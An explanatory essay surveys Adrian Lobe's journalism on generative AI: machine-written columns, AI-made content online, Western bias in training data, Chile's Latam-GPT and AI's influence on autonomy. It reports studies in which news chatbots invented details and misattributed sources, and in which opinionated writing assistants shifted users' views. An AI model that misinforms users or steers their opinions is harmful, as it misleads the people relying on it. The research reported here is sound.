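# Adrian Lobe on generative AI and language models

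## Who Adrian Lobe is and what he has written about AI

Adrian Lobe is a German-language journalist who writes essays and commentary on digital technology. taz, a left-leaning Berlin daily, lists twenty pieces by him, published between August 2022 and June 2026. The Munich publisher C.H. Beck has published two of his books, one about surveillance and one about the early internet. Since early 2023, much of his journalism has been about generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing material.

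Lobe's interest in AI is social and political. He has written about journalism now that anyone can produce a passable editorial, about the mass of machine-made text online, and about the mostly Western sources from which AI systems learn. He has also written about how free people are when software helps shape their decisions, and about the plans of technology executives such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT.

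### Two books from before ChatGPT

In *Speichern und Strafen* (2020), Lobe argues that people are building a prison out of data and moving into it voluntarily. Phones, fitness trackers and voice assistants record what their owners do. Companies and states use the records to predict and steer behaviour, and the people affected can hardly find out who judged them or why. The title means "Store and Punish" and plays on *Überwachen und Strafen*, the German title of *Discipline and Punish* by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Boedicker (2020), reviewing the book for the journal *FIfF-Kommunikation*, thought the title well chosen. C.H. Beck offers the book to foreign publishers as *Save and Punish* and describes Siri, Alexa and Cortana as "history's friendliest wardens".

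Lobe takes two ideas from Foucault. The better known is the panopticon, a circular prison with a guard in a central tower who can see into every cell. Since the inmates never know whether the guard is looking, they behave as if he always were. The other is "governmentality", Foucault's word for a way of ruling that developed when governments began to see their subjects as a population, with birth rates, illnesses and eating habits. To rule a population, they had to count it, so statistics became a central tool of government. Lobe adds that technology companies now do much of the counting. Facebook records its users' age, religion and profession, Apple counts the steps of some 800 million iPhone owners, and Google can see who is searching for baby formula.

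Lobe thinks that whoever does the counting also gains the power to decide what is normal, a power that church and state used to hold. He follows the media theorist Matteo Pasquinelli, who argues that the norm now emerges from calculations over masses of data, and adds that such a norm is harder to resist. A pupil could rebel against a school and a pacifist could refuse to carry a weapon, but "computer commands cannot be disobeyed", and a person turned away by a face-recognition system has nobody to complain to. Lobe compares this person to Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns why he was arrested.

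The evidence for all this is uneven. Some of it comes from systems in use, such as CityScore, which Boston uses to rate its own services every day, including pothole repairs and library visits. Other evidence comes from patents. Google obtained one for a home system that could use a kitchen camera to work out how many people live in the house. Amazon applied for one on software that recognises accents, which Lobe thinks could be used to check where refugees come from. Companies can seek patents for products they never build, but Lobe moves rather quickly from Google's patent to describing the company as already governing the household.

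The prison metaphor also has a problem, because prisoners cannot leave, whereas people can take off a fitness tracker. Lobe replies that this is an open prison with its inmates on day release, and that people's data stay in custody wherever they go. His reply is more convincing for credit ratings than for step counters.

Lobe's *Mach das Internet aus, ich muss telefonieren* is a lighter book, published by C.H. Beck on 15 September 2022 and listed in English as *Get off the internet, I need the phone*. It is a satirical history of the internet in Germany in the 1990s and early 2000s, when going online required a hissing modem and tied up the household's telephone line. According to the publisher, the early web was clumsy and expensive but left people in peace more, because they could ignore a message without worrying their friends and visit a website without being tracked. The period had both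 enthusiasts and sceptics. One chapter is about the stock-market fever of those years, when the actor Manfred Krug advertised Telekom shares. Bill Gates, by contrast, at first thought the internet was hype.

### Language models and the arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks after that book came out. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the words "The minister rejected the", the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, high for "proposal" or "criticism" and very low for "umbrella". The program picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Repeating these steps enough times produces a whole article. Because each pick is random, the same request can lead to different answers.

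The probabilities come from the training data, the texts and other material from which a model learns. During training, the model predicts how a text continues, compares its prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It learns grammar and facts such as the names of ministers from the texts, without anyone entering them by hand. Lobe's complaint about Western sources therefore concerns more than an engineering detail, because a model that has learned mainly from one part of the world will tend to continue sentences as people there would.

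A model with only this first training is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because its training data includes lists of questions. Developers therefore usually train it further to answer requests. OpenAI made ChatGPT by taking GPT-3, which it had released in June 2020, and training it further on tens of thousands of examples to suit it to human conversation.

The core technology was more than two years old when most people first encountered it. From November 2022, anyone with a browser could ask for a text in ordinary German and get one, though at first the system could take into account only roughly 3,000 words at a time. In Duden's *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache* (2024), the journalist Christoph Drösser recalls that most people heard of the technology only after it opened to the public, and he advises his readers to hurry because the book might be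 out of date by tomorrow.

*3 Jahre ChatGPT*, an interim review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, reports that ChatGPT spread faster than any app before it and that Germany had more subscribers than any other country in Europe. Users were younger, better educated and more often male than the population at large. Companies were mostly still experimenting. Many of Lobe's readers will have used the software he criticises.

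In *KI und Journalismus*, Lobe (2026) calls language models nothing but statistics programs, even if their name includes the word "large". This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it settles little about what the programs can do, because predicting text well can require other abilities. Being able to calculate, for example, helps a program predict the last line of a calculation. Statistics also appears in Lobe's 2020 book, as the instrument the powerful use to keep track of everyone else. By 2026 he is writing about statistics programs that are open to everyone and produce leading articles.

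### The articles in taz

On the day ChatGPT was released, taz published a piece by Lobe about data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information. His two earlier pieces in the newspaper's list were about smart cities and a Bavarian scheme to reward green behaviour. None of the three mentions AI in its headline or in the short summary under it. Eight weeks after the release, he was writing about the sources of language models, and he has continued to write about the subject.

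The following list gives his articles on generative AI and the industry around it. Editors often write headlines and standfirsts, so their wording may not be Lobe's.

| Date | Headline | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | *Geschichten von morgen* ("Stories of tomorrow") | The mainly Western training data of AI systems, and the need for more diversity |
| 26 February 2023 | *Der berechnete Mensch* ("The calculated human") | Human autonomy when AI systems influence decisions |
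| 9 May 2023 | *Digitale Sexpuppen* ("Digital sex dolls") | Pornographic pictures from image generators, some with the heads of celebrities |
| 28 July 2023 | *Die Klimakiller-Intelligenz* ("The climate-killer intelligence") | The ecological footprint of AI |
| 10 August 2023 | *Das Auge als Ausweis* ("The eye as identity card") | Sam Altman's plan to scan everybody's eyes and so protect people from AI |
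| 29 March 2024 | *KI killt das Web* ("AI is killing the web") | The mass of low-value machine-made content online |
| 28 October 2025 | *Die Bots sollen indigene Sprachen lernen* ("The bots are to learn indigenous languages") | A Chilean language model for local languages and cultures, and the threat from Big Tech |
| 2 March 2026 | *Künstliche Intelligenz macht keine Impulskäufe* ("Artificial intelligence doesn't buy on impulse") | AI agents, language models that can act for a user, and their meeting place Moltbook |
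| 22 June 2026 | *Endlich ich!* ("Me at last!") | Journalism and individuality after the arrival of machine-made opinion pieces |

Two more pieces touch on other kinds of AI. In March 2023 Lobe wrote about the American data company Palantir, whose software helps Ukraine follow Russian troop movements, and in November 2025 he wrote about telepathy as a business. In total, eleven of the twenty pieces have AI in the headline or standfirst, and six of those date from 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. The other nine cover a wide range of subjects, including climate change and violence, the quarrel between generations over money, and the data leak at the genetics company 23andMe.

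The newspaper taz lists nothing by Lobe between 29 March 2024 and 1 April 2025, and his next article on AI listed there appeared in October 2025. He may have published elsewhere, but the list doesn't show what he thought about AI during those nineteen months of fast technical change.

The descriptions above of most of these articles are also based only on the headline and standfirst, which are better evidence of an article's topic than of its argument. Five of the eleven standfirsts end in a question, such as whether the internet can still be saved or where autonomy remains, without showing how Lobe answers it. The description of *Endlich ich!* is the only one that also draws on his own sentences, from the opening of the commentary.

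### What a newspaper essay can establish

Lobe mainly writes short essays for the culture or opinion pages. The German culture section, the *Feuilleton*, has long published arguments about politics and technology alongside reviews of plays and novels. taz labels two of his twenty pieces *Kommentar* (opinion): *Endlich ich!* and a March 2024 text about the uproar over an edited photograph of the British royal family. The rest carry only his name, though some of their standfirsts are as opinionated as any commentary. The standfirst of the piece on Altman's eye scans, for example, ends with the verdict that storing biometric data tends to do harm.

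The start of *Endlich ich!* is a good example of his method. Lobe opens with a short sentence stating his thesis that artificial intelligence is an insult to the author. He then turns to two cases that were already in the news. Mario Voigt, the premier of the state of Thuringia, had published an AI-generated article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and Mathias Döpfner, the head of the media company Axel Springer, had answered the criticism with an AI-generated article of his own in *Welt am Sonntag*. Lobe takes the facts as reported and adds his interpretation that hardly anything except injured pride can explain why people got so excited.

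An essay of this sort can offer an explanation that nobody had put so clearly, and readers can test it by looking for another that fits the same facts. Here, for example, people may simply dislike not knowing who or what wrote the article they are reading. Two cases can't show how many politicians publish machine-made text or how journalists in general feel about it. That would require counting articles or surveying a newsroom. A headline like "AI is killing the web" also needs measurements to support it, because it makes a claim about quantity and cause. An essayist can use other people's measurements, and the claim is then as reliable as those measurements.

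Striking phrases also suit the form. In the 2020 book Lobe coins "Datacene" for an age in which data have become a geological force, and "micro arrests" for moments when a camera identifies a face. Such terms make a pattern easy to recognise, but they can also make it look more uniform than it is. "Micro arrest", for example, covers both a phone unlocking for its owner and a police camera identifying a face at a railway station.

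Lobe occasionally seems to report from first-hand experience. In May 2026, shortly before Meta was due to close its virtual-reality platform, Horizon Worlds, taz published his farewell to it, with a standfirst that promised a last tour. One visitor's experience on such a tour also provides modest evidence about a platform that Meta had once presented as the future.

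## Journalism, authorship and the flood of machine-made text

When Lobe's commentary *Endlich ich!* ("Me at last!") appeared on 22 June 2026, German newspapers had been arguing about machine-written articles for at least a week. Besides the articles by Voigt and Döpfner, there was the case of Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, editor-at-large of the Berlin daily *Tagesspiegel*, who had used AI for several opinion pieces. Leclere (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus*, called this plainly wrong and warned that journalists who generate their texts are abolishing themselves. Lobe sounds less alarmed, and his headline makes the arrival of AI seem almost like good news for writers.

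### The argument of *Endlich ich!*

Lobe calls the insult to the author a *Kränkung*, a wound to someone's pride, and German readers will probably think of Sigmund Freud. Freud counted three such wounds to humanity: Copernicus showed that the earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and Freud himself argued through psychoanalysis that people are not even masters of their own minds. The columnists' loss of their monopoly on the leading article is minor by comparison, so if Lobe intends the allusion, he is mocking his colleagues a little.

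He attributes the wound to free programs that now let anyone write a leading article or a news report without having attended a university or a school of journalism. He is largely right about leading articles, although nobody in Germany ever needed a diploma to work as a journalist. Writers needed skill and an editor willing to print them, and the software supplies only the skill. He is half right about news reports. German newsrooms automated some sports, financial and weather news before ChatGPT, because the facts arrive as data. A report on a council meeting is harder to automate because, although a model can write it, someone has to attend or record the meeting first.

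According to the standfirst, AI is very good at "pseudo-objective" simulated discourse, and real journalism begins only after that, with the courage to be individual. Simulated discourse is text that sounds like balanced debate though nobody in it holds a view. Asked whether German motorways should have a speed limit, a chatbot will typically list the lives and fuel saved, then personal freedom and journey times, and recommend a compromise. Real people argue each of these points, but the balance comes from the form of the answer. "Pseudo-objective" is a good name for this, because a question with a much more one-sided answer can easily get the same treatment.

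The diagnosis of injured pride is the weakest part, because other explanations of the uproar were already in print. Niewendick (2026), in *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus*, saw a danger to trust when AI writes articles secretly, which is an objection to deception. The *Märkische Oderzeitung*, a regional newspaper in Brandenburg, described a fear of being replaceable, which is partly a fear of losing income. A journalist might feel injured pride without this fear, or the reverse, depending on temperament and job security. Comparing reactions to openly labelled and secret machine articles would help, because the label should make little difference if pride were the whole explanation.

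The conclusion about journalism also doesn't follow from the praise of the machine. AI's skill at one kind of writing shows that such writing has become easy to produce, not that it was never real journalism. A fair summary of a pension reform is useful to readers whether a person or a program wrote it. And if real journalism is defined as whatever machines can't do, the definition will cover less work each time they improve.

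### Voice, judgement and reporting

How much would remain depends on what "individuality" means. It could mean a personal voice that regular readers recognise without seeing the columnist's name, or a judgement that readers can hold someone responsible for. Journalism also involves human work that has little to do with individuality, such as going somewhere, asking people questions and finding out what nobody had written down.

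The standfirst fits judgement best, with voice as a sign of it. A writer needs courage to take an unpopular position under their own name, but not to have distinctive punctuation. Taking such a position is likely to reduce the writer's reach, since Kohout (2026) writes in *Verflachung von Online-Inhalten durch KI* that real resistance does so, whereas complaints about the lack of a counterculture do well with the algorithms. Lobe's commentary touches on reporting only in a photo caption, which praises the *Times* for its new motto, "fewer, better stories". An editor may well have written the caption, and "better" could mean better researched or simply better written.

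If an editor tells a model to write a furious column against the speed limit in the style of a well-known columnist, with no concessions to the other side, the pseudo-objectivity disappears. It was a default that one sentence of instruction could change. If individuality means voice, whether the column has it depends on how well the model imitates the columnist.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this for literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers trained in American creative-writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. A group of 159 trained writers and lay readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

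When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers clearly preferred the human texts. The odds ratios were 0.16 for fidelity to the author's style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower values favor the human text. Lay readers gave mixed verdicts. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers preferred the machine text, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. Lay readers also shifted toward the machine text. The median cost was 81 dollars per author.

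Unlike a literary passage, a newspaper column has to respond to the week's news, and its readers may care whether the columnist believes what they write. The study also tested short excerpts, so it is little evidence of whether a model could keep a reader's interest through years of weekly columns. But columns are short, and a columnist with a long career has left a large archive to train a model on. Personal voice therefore looks like a weak defence of journalism, and it was weak well before Lobe published his commentary.

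Judgement holds up better as a standard. Casdorff's articles carried the name of a prominent journalist, so readers could blame him, and they did. Grimberg (2026), in *KI-Artikel von Mathias Döpfner*, points out that many texts ought to carry a notice that aides or press officers may have contributed, and asks what changes if AI contributes too. A state premier like Voigt is responsible for an article under his name, whoever drafted it. By this standard, a politician may sign a machine's draft just as he signs a speechwriter's, provided he has made up his mind about what it argues.

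Columnists have less freedom to use generated text, because readers assume they formed the opinions they sign. A columnist who merely approves a plausible text takes responsibility for an opinion, and risks a reputation on it, without having worked out what to say. That seems to be the real offence in a secretly generated column, and Lobe's word "courage" captures it fairly well.

In *Dieser Text stammt zu 95% von einem Menschen*, a taz blog post from October 2026, Lalon Sander describes sometimes using language models for preliminary research, translation, technical editing, headline ideas and fact checks. Sander asks which parts of a text still come from the writer, and above all which could have come *only* from that writer. This is close to Lobe's standard. It suits an essay but is the wrong standard for news, because two competent reporters covering the same budget vote should write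 much the same story.

Reporting is the hardest of the three to replace, and Lobe's formula barely covers it. A model can imitate the columnist's anger about a closed swimming pool and search the council's published minutes. But if the minutes leave out why the pool closed, someone has to find the caretaker and persuade him to talk. He may talk to a journalist because he knows her and can hold her to a promise.

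### Patrick Viol's objection

In *Der Geist in der Maschine*, published in the weekly *Jungle World*, Viol (2026) argues that human authorship guarantees neither journalistic quality nor truthfulness. His example is a report by Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, about a shop that sells "modest fashion", clothing that covers women in accordance with sharia. The Muslim couple who run the shop speak in the report, as do an acquaintance and a customer. The husband compares women to mobile phones and the clothing to a case that protects something valuable. Nobody in the report contradicts him or discusses the religious rules behind the clothes. Viol adds that ChatGPT criticised both omissions.

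He never mentions Lobe. He attacks the journalist Leclere by name for demanding "real" journalism by real people when, he thinks, she should have demanded more truthful journalism. He considers this a populist habit because it examines the speaker instead of the text. The objection also applies to Lobe, whose standfirst promises "real" journalism and locates it in the individual.

Viol is right about the guarantee, since one bad report is enough to refute it. His comparison with ChatGPT proves less, because finding gaps in a finished report is easier than producing the report, and a chatbot asked for criticism will usually offer some. One broadcast also can't show how often human journalists fail in this way.

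Lobe says that real journalism *begins* with individuality, so he could reply, although he doesn't, that individual journalism can still be bad. The broadcaster's report could even serve as an example for him, because it lacked a reporter with the courage to contradict the shopkeeper. The two men also have fairly similar views of the trade. Viol suspects that machine-made opinion pieces could get into print because commentary had long consisted of stock phrases such as "social cohesion" and "respect", which would mean that some of the discourse AI now simulates was already simulated.

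Viol and Lobe do disagree about the remedy. Viol wants better reasons and more demanding language, while the remedy in Lobe's standfirst is courage, which a writer can have and still be completely wrong. Viol has the stronger case on opinion pieces, since readers can check an argument without knowing who made it. But his charge of populism is weak when applied to reporting. If a journalist writes that a minister shouted at an official behind closed doors, most readers can't check it, and their only evidence is that this person, working for this newspaper, says so. Asking whether the journalist exists and was there is then part of checking the facts.

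The wider dispute didn't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. Viol places critics at taz and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and defenders at Axel Springer and the *Berliner Zeitung*, while Fromm (2026), in *KI im Journalismus*, reported that the media industry couldn't agree whether there was a scandal. On 10 May, in an essay for taz, Stephan Weichert had already warned that media workers who use AI are digging their own graves, and had called for critical judgement and credibility to be rescued. Engeler (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, went much further on 21 June, declaring AI incompatible with free societies by design and urging the left to follow the Luddites, British workers who fought the new looms in the early nineteenth century. Lobe's commentary, which appeared in the same newspaper a day later, takes AI as given.

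### *KI killt das Web*

Two years earlier, in a March 2024 article for taz, Lobe had written about the same software from the reader's point of view. The word *Vermüllung*, meaning the pollution of the web with rubbish, appears above the headline. According to the standfirst, the web is overflowing with AI-made rubbish now that nearly everyone can use the technology. The standfirst ends with the question of whether the internet can still be saved.

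The standfirst attributes the flood to public access to the software, but access explains only part of it. People also need a reason to publish what they generate, and advertising often provides one. A page that will earn twenty cents isn't worth an afternoon of a writer's time, but it is worth generating if the text costs a fraction of a cent. Nobody can take the software back from the public, but search engines and advertising networks could make such pages less profitable. That is at least one practical answer to the question about rescue, though the standfirst doesn't offer it.

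"Rubbish" also covers several different complaints. A generated recipe for banana bread may be correct and still add nothing to the thousands already online. A false article about a vaccine does harm even if it is well written, and a human may have written it. Nobody can establish the origin of some other texts, a few of which are excellent. The usual descriptions don't separate these complaints. De Diego Cerezo (2026), in *Los expertos advierten que Internet puede morir ahogado en basura digital*, lists books, music, pictures, pseudo-news and "absurd or false" videos in a single sentence, and a documentary presented in DW's *AI* (2026) describes a digital world drowning in "synthetic trash". Neither description includes a measurement.

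Measurements of quantity support Lobe's headline. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), Graphite, an American firm that advises companies on search engines, ran 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 through an AI detector. It counted an article as machine-made if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. The machine-made share reached about 39 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release, four months before Lobe's article, and passed half in November 2024. By then its growth had slowed, and it stayed near half.

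Ahrefs, which sells software for analysing websites, found AI-generated content in 74 per cent of 900,000 new pages from April 2025. The firm counted any page with some machine-made text, so a shop's product description polished by a chatbot counted the same as a fully generated post on a fake travel blog. Most of the pages mixed human and machine writing, and only 2.5 per cent were purely machine-made.

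Neither study shows that AI is killing the web. Graphite also found that humans had written 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results, so much of the machine-made text apparently reaches few readers. More fundamentally, both firms measured where texts came from, which is not a direct measure of their value or truth. They also relied on detectors, which can fail. When Chakrabarty and colleagues tried detectors on their imitations, the software flagged 97 per cent of the passages from models that had only been given instructions, but only 3 per cent of those from the model trained on an author's complete works. The firms' figures could therefore miss careful imitations.

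The better evidence on false text comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. It examines chatbots' answers, a different channel from the one in Lobe's headline. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31 per cent of answers. One answer in five had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

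The percentages describe the assistants of mid-2025, whose makers have since replaced the underlying models. The kind of failure still matters for Lobe's argument. An assistant can add an invented detail to a sound report from a public broadcaster, and the reader may blame the broadcaster. Clearing the web of junk wouldn't prevent that. Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, note that younger people in particular increasingly use chatbots for news, and ask whether chatbots give them reliable information from relevant and varied sources.

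The complaint about text of unknown origin leads back to *Endlich ich!*. In *Ist da wer?*, a piece on how taz intends to handle AI, Barbara Junge (2026) says human and machine writing are becoming harder to tell apart. The American journalist Jason Koebler, whose essay Willison (2026) recommends on his blog, calls the result the "Zombie Internet". He means people talking to bots, people talking to people, and people sending AI agents to talk to other people, all in the same places. The older phrase "Dead Internet" meant bots talking to bots. Koebler finds the constant filtering exhausting and thinks machine prose is starting to distort the way humans write.

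This creates an awkward problem for a writer who follows Lobe's advice. In the taz blog post, Sander recalls writing in a project report that the team had used no AI, and adding "Bewusst nicht" ("Deliberately not"). Someone then asked whether AI had written the post. It hadn't, but Sander understood the question because the rhythm of those two sentences now feels computer-generated.

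## Whose language the models speak and who decides

Readers can learn to recognise machine prose by its rhythm, but its outlook is harder to notice, especially for people who share it. Lobe took up this problem in *Geschichten von morgen* ("Stories of tomorrow"), which taz published on 26 January 2023. According to the standfirst, AIs write great texts but learn mainly from Western sources and need more diversity.

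### Western sources

The cultural assumptions in a model show most clearly when it handles a text from elsewhere. *ChatGPT und algorithmischer Kolonialismus*, an essay from the Humanistische Union, a German civil-rights organisation, gives an example involving GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made ChatGPT. Given a text about gun law, GPT-3 treated the matter mainly in terms of the Second Amendment, the American constitutional right to bear arms, and so changed the text's message. The essay attributes this to the training data and claims that no AI can be more reasonable than the majority of its data. That is too strong, since developers train models further and can discourage opinions that are common online. But developers correct the faults they notice, and an American is less likely than a German to notice an American assumption.

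Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, explains part of the mechanism with Zipf's law. In a large collection of text, the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common one, and the thousandth roughly a thousandth as often. Latin American names and dialect words rank low in global collections of web pages. A model therefore learns little about them, because they appear rarely in its training data unless its developers add regional texts.

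Lobe's claim has held up fairly well. For *The Silicon Gaze*, a study published in January 2026, Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham analysed more than 20 million ChatGPT queries. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), the questions ranged from where people are more beautiful to which country is safer, and the answers systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions. The beauty question is the better test because nobody can look up the answer, so a steady preference for rich countries is evidence about the model. Safety can be partly measured, and a model that ranks Denmark above a country at war is right. A Euronews report also titled *The Silicon Gaze* (Desmarais, 2026) identifies the model as 4o-mini, which was already old, so the figures don't describe the chatbots of late 2026.

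In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Barkin (2026) found that language models kept a Western worldview even when they were fluent in several languages. A chatbot could therefore write faultless Indonesian and still give a student in Jakarta the career advice of an American school counsellor. This matters for Lobe's remedy because adding languages does not necessarily add points of view.

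Even a wider range of viewpoints may not be enough. Kerche, Zook and Graham call bias a structural feature of generative AI and distinguish five kinds, which the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026) lists as availability, pattern, averaging, trope and proxy bias. New sources should help most with availability bias, because the web has far more text about some places than others. They would probably help less with proxy bias, where a model answers a vague question by substituting something easier to find. For example, a model that rates a nation's artistic talent by its famous museums would still do so after training on more Bolivian novels.

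A foresight note for the Austrian Parliament mentions two worries, the mainly American English training data and Europe's growing dependence on global corporations. A model from Chile shows that one problem can exist without the other, though people easily confuse them because the same firms choose the data and own the models.

### A Chilean model built on Meta's

Lobe's article *Die Bots sollen indigene Sprachen lernen* ("The bots are to learn indigenous languages") appeared on 28 October 2025. According to its standfirst, Chile has developed a language model that accounts for local languages and cultures, but Big Tech threatens technological independence. Technological independence here means that a country or community can build and run its own models without relying on a few foreign firms.

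The description fits Latam-GPT, a project led by CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. The model was not yet public when the article appeared. In February 2025, Valverde had given June as the launch date (*Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power*, 2025). The date later moved to September, and Chile launched the model on 10 February 2026 at an event where President Gabriel Boric spoke (Dawn, *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, 2026).

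CENIA's reasons for building Latam-GPT resemble those in *Geschichten von morgen*. Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* reports that when CENIA's engineers asked ChatGPT for the most recent relevant books and novels from Chile, it offered little except titles by Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973. In a launch report on SpaceDaily, CENIA's director, Alvaro Soto, acknowledges that foreign models do have Latin American data, but says the proportion is "fairly small". The report adds that ChatGPT portrays a typical Chilean man in a poncho with the Andes behind him.

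Universities, libraries, foundations and government bodies in at least eight countries contributed to the new model or its data. The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025) reports that the material includes academic archives, news stories and oral histories recorded on paper. Florez, who leads the project's pre-training, says web crawlers had never collected many of the regional sources. Indigenous languages are less prominent than Lobe's headline might suggest. Florez describes the general web text as being in Spanish, Portuguese and English. CENIA has also worked with Indigenous institutions on tools for languages such as Rapa Nui, spoken on Easter Island, according to the Internet Society's *From Easter Island to South America*.

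LatamGPT adds its regional material to an American model, Llama 3.1, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets others download and adapt. The project lists its work on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as "Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0". Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Cost explains the choice. Florez uses a rule of thumb for the number of calculations in training:

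calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take 39 days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips and cost about 1.2 million dollars. Training an existing model further on 300 billion tokens takes six days and costs about 360,000 dollars. But Florez puts Llama's original training at 15.6 trillion tokens, so the new material would make up only about 2 per cent of the model's total training data.

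Even that small share of new material can make a model lose some of what it learned before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Florez reports a fall from 73 to 63 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The team tried making smaller adjustments during training and repeating scientific and technical material. Adding regional knowledge can therefore reduce a model's general knowledge, which is not obvious from a call for more diversity.

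The project also needed foreign help with computing. Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) mentions a role for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS also presented the model alongside CENIA, Chile's government and the regional development bank CAF, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026). Digital Watch's *Latam-GPT signals new AI ambition in Latin America* reports that a new supercomputer is due to support the model later. Intelligent CIO LATAM describes the supercomputing centre at Chile's University of Tarapacá as a pillar of the project. Chile could then rent less computing time abroad, but it would still have to import the chips.

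So Chile has gained some independence, though less than the phrase "Chilean language model" implies. Meta can't take back or switch off a model that others have already downloaded. But it can decline to publish the next one, and CENIA would then have to find another base model or pay to train one from scratch.

### Who owns the models

In Lobe's 2020 book, technology companies gain power by counting people and deciding what is normal. The 2025 standfirst concerns a different kind of power, over countries that want to build something of their own. Florez, who puts the economic case more bluntly, expects AI to do most knowledge work by 2030, with the owners of the models collecting the gains while "the rest of the world rents it". The owners would also decide what to censor, what to charge and which models to discontinue.

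The forecast may be too confident about 2030, but the last point doesn't depend on it. A ministry that builds its services on a rented model already has a problem if the supplier withdraws that model. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *KI Innovation beruht auf Commons nicht Big Tech*, Sebastian Koth calls for public, decentralised and open AI infrastructure instead. He points out that today's AI grew out of decades of cooperation between scientists at public institutions, and that most of the data behind the big models was publicly accessible. This is a good argument about what the public deserves, but it is less helpful on how the public should pay for the computers.

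Small public models may also lag too far behind for anyone to want them. Valverde reported that Latam-GPT was meant to match ChatGPT 3.5, which launched in 2022. By the time Latam-GPT launched in February 2026, that target was more than three years old. In summer 2026 its Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads of the finished model, and one user had reported that it got stuck repeating the word "assistant". The download count doesn't suggest strong demand, though it doesn't measure the audience, since the model is intended for developers and one download can serve many people.

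How much the lag matters depends on the job. A national library sorting old parliamentary speeches may prefer a modest model that recognizes the names in them and runs on the library's own computers. A software company will probably rent the best model available, because its competitors will. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) cites Switzerland's language model as proof that a country can build its own, but says Latin America's prospects depend on the political will to invest for the long term. At Florez's prices, most governments could afford a single training run, but they would have to keep paying for new ones and for the people who know how to do them.

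### Influence, manipulation and delegation

Even if a country owned its model, its citizens could still follow it without thinking. Lobe's *Der berechnete Mensch* ("The calculated human"), published on 26 February 2023, focuses on the individual. The standfirst lists algorithms, ready-made phrases and smart fridges as examples of AI systems that influence decisions, and raises the question of what this means for autonomy.

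The word "influence" is too broad here. A fridge that signals when the milk is running low influences its owner, much as a note from a flatmate would. If the manufacturer secretly takes money from a dairy to recommend its milk, it manipulates the owner, because he would find the recommendation much less persuasive if he knew about the payment. If the fridge orders the milk by itself, the owner no longer makes the choice.

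None of this was new in 2023. An article in the journal of FIfF (2016), a German association of computer professionals, had already described advice so plausible that people follow it without noticing, operators who adjust algorithms to nudge people in an intended direction, and machines that take over decisions with real consequences. Language models made the ready-made phrases much more powerful, because software could now suggest whole sentences of argument as well as closings like "Kind regards".

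Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested the effect with GPT-3 in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue and was set to argue that social media is either good or bad. A separate group of 500 judges assessed the posts. The posts tended to favor the assistant's side, and a survey afterwards found that the writers' own opinions had shifted too.

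A company that secretly did this to its customers would be manipulating them. But the survey came right after the writing, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinions lasted until the next day.

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States complete writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western styles of writing and gave the Americans a greater gain in efficiency. The study is small, but it connects Lobe's two articles from early 2023 because it shows that the bias he had criticised in the sources can reach people's own sentences without anyone intending it.

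Letting a machine decide isn't always a loss. Someone who has a program pay the electricity bill gives up a decision he never enjoyed, and he can cancel the arrangement. *Kompetent eigene Entscheidungen treffen?* (2020), from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, calls for technical systems that leave people able to take responsibility, which is a useful standard for delegation. A fridge that orders milk meets it if the owner set the limits, can see what was ordered and can return it.

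### Moltbook and the shopping agents

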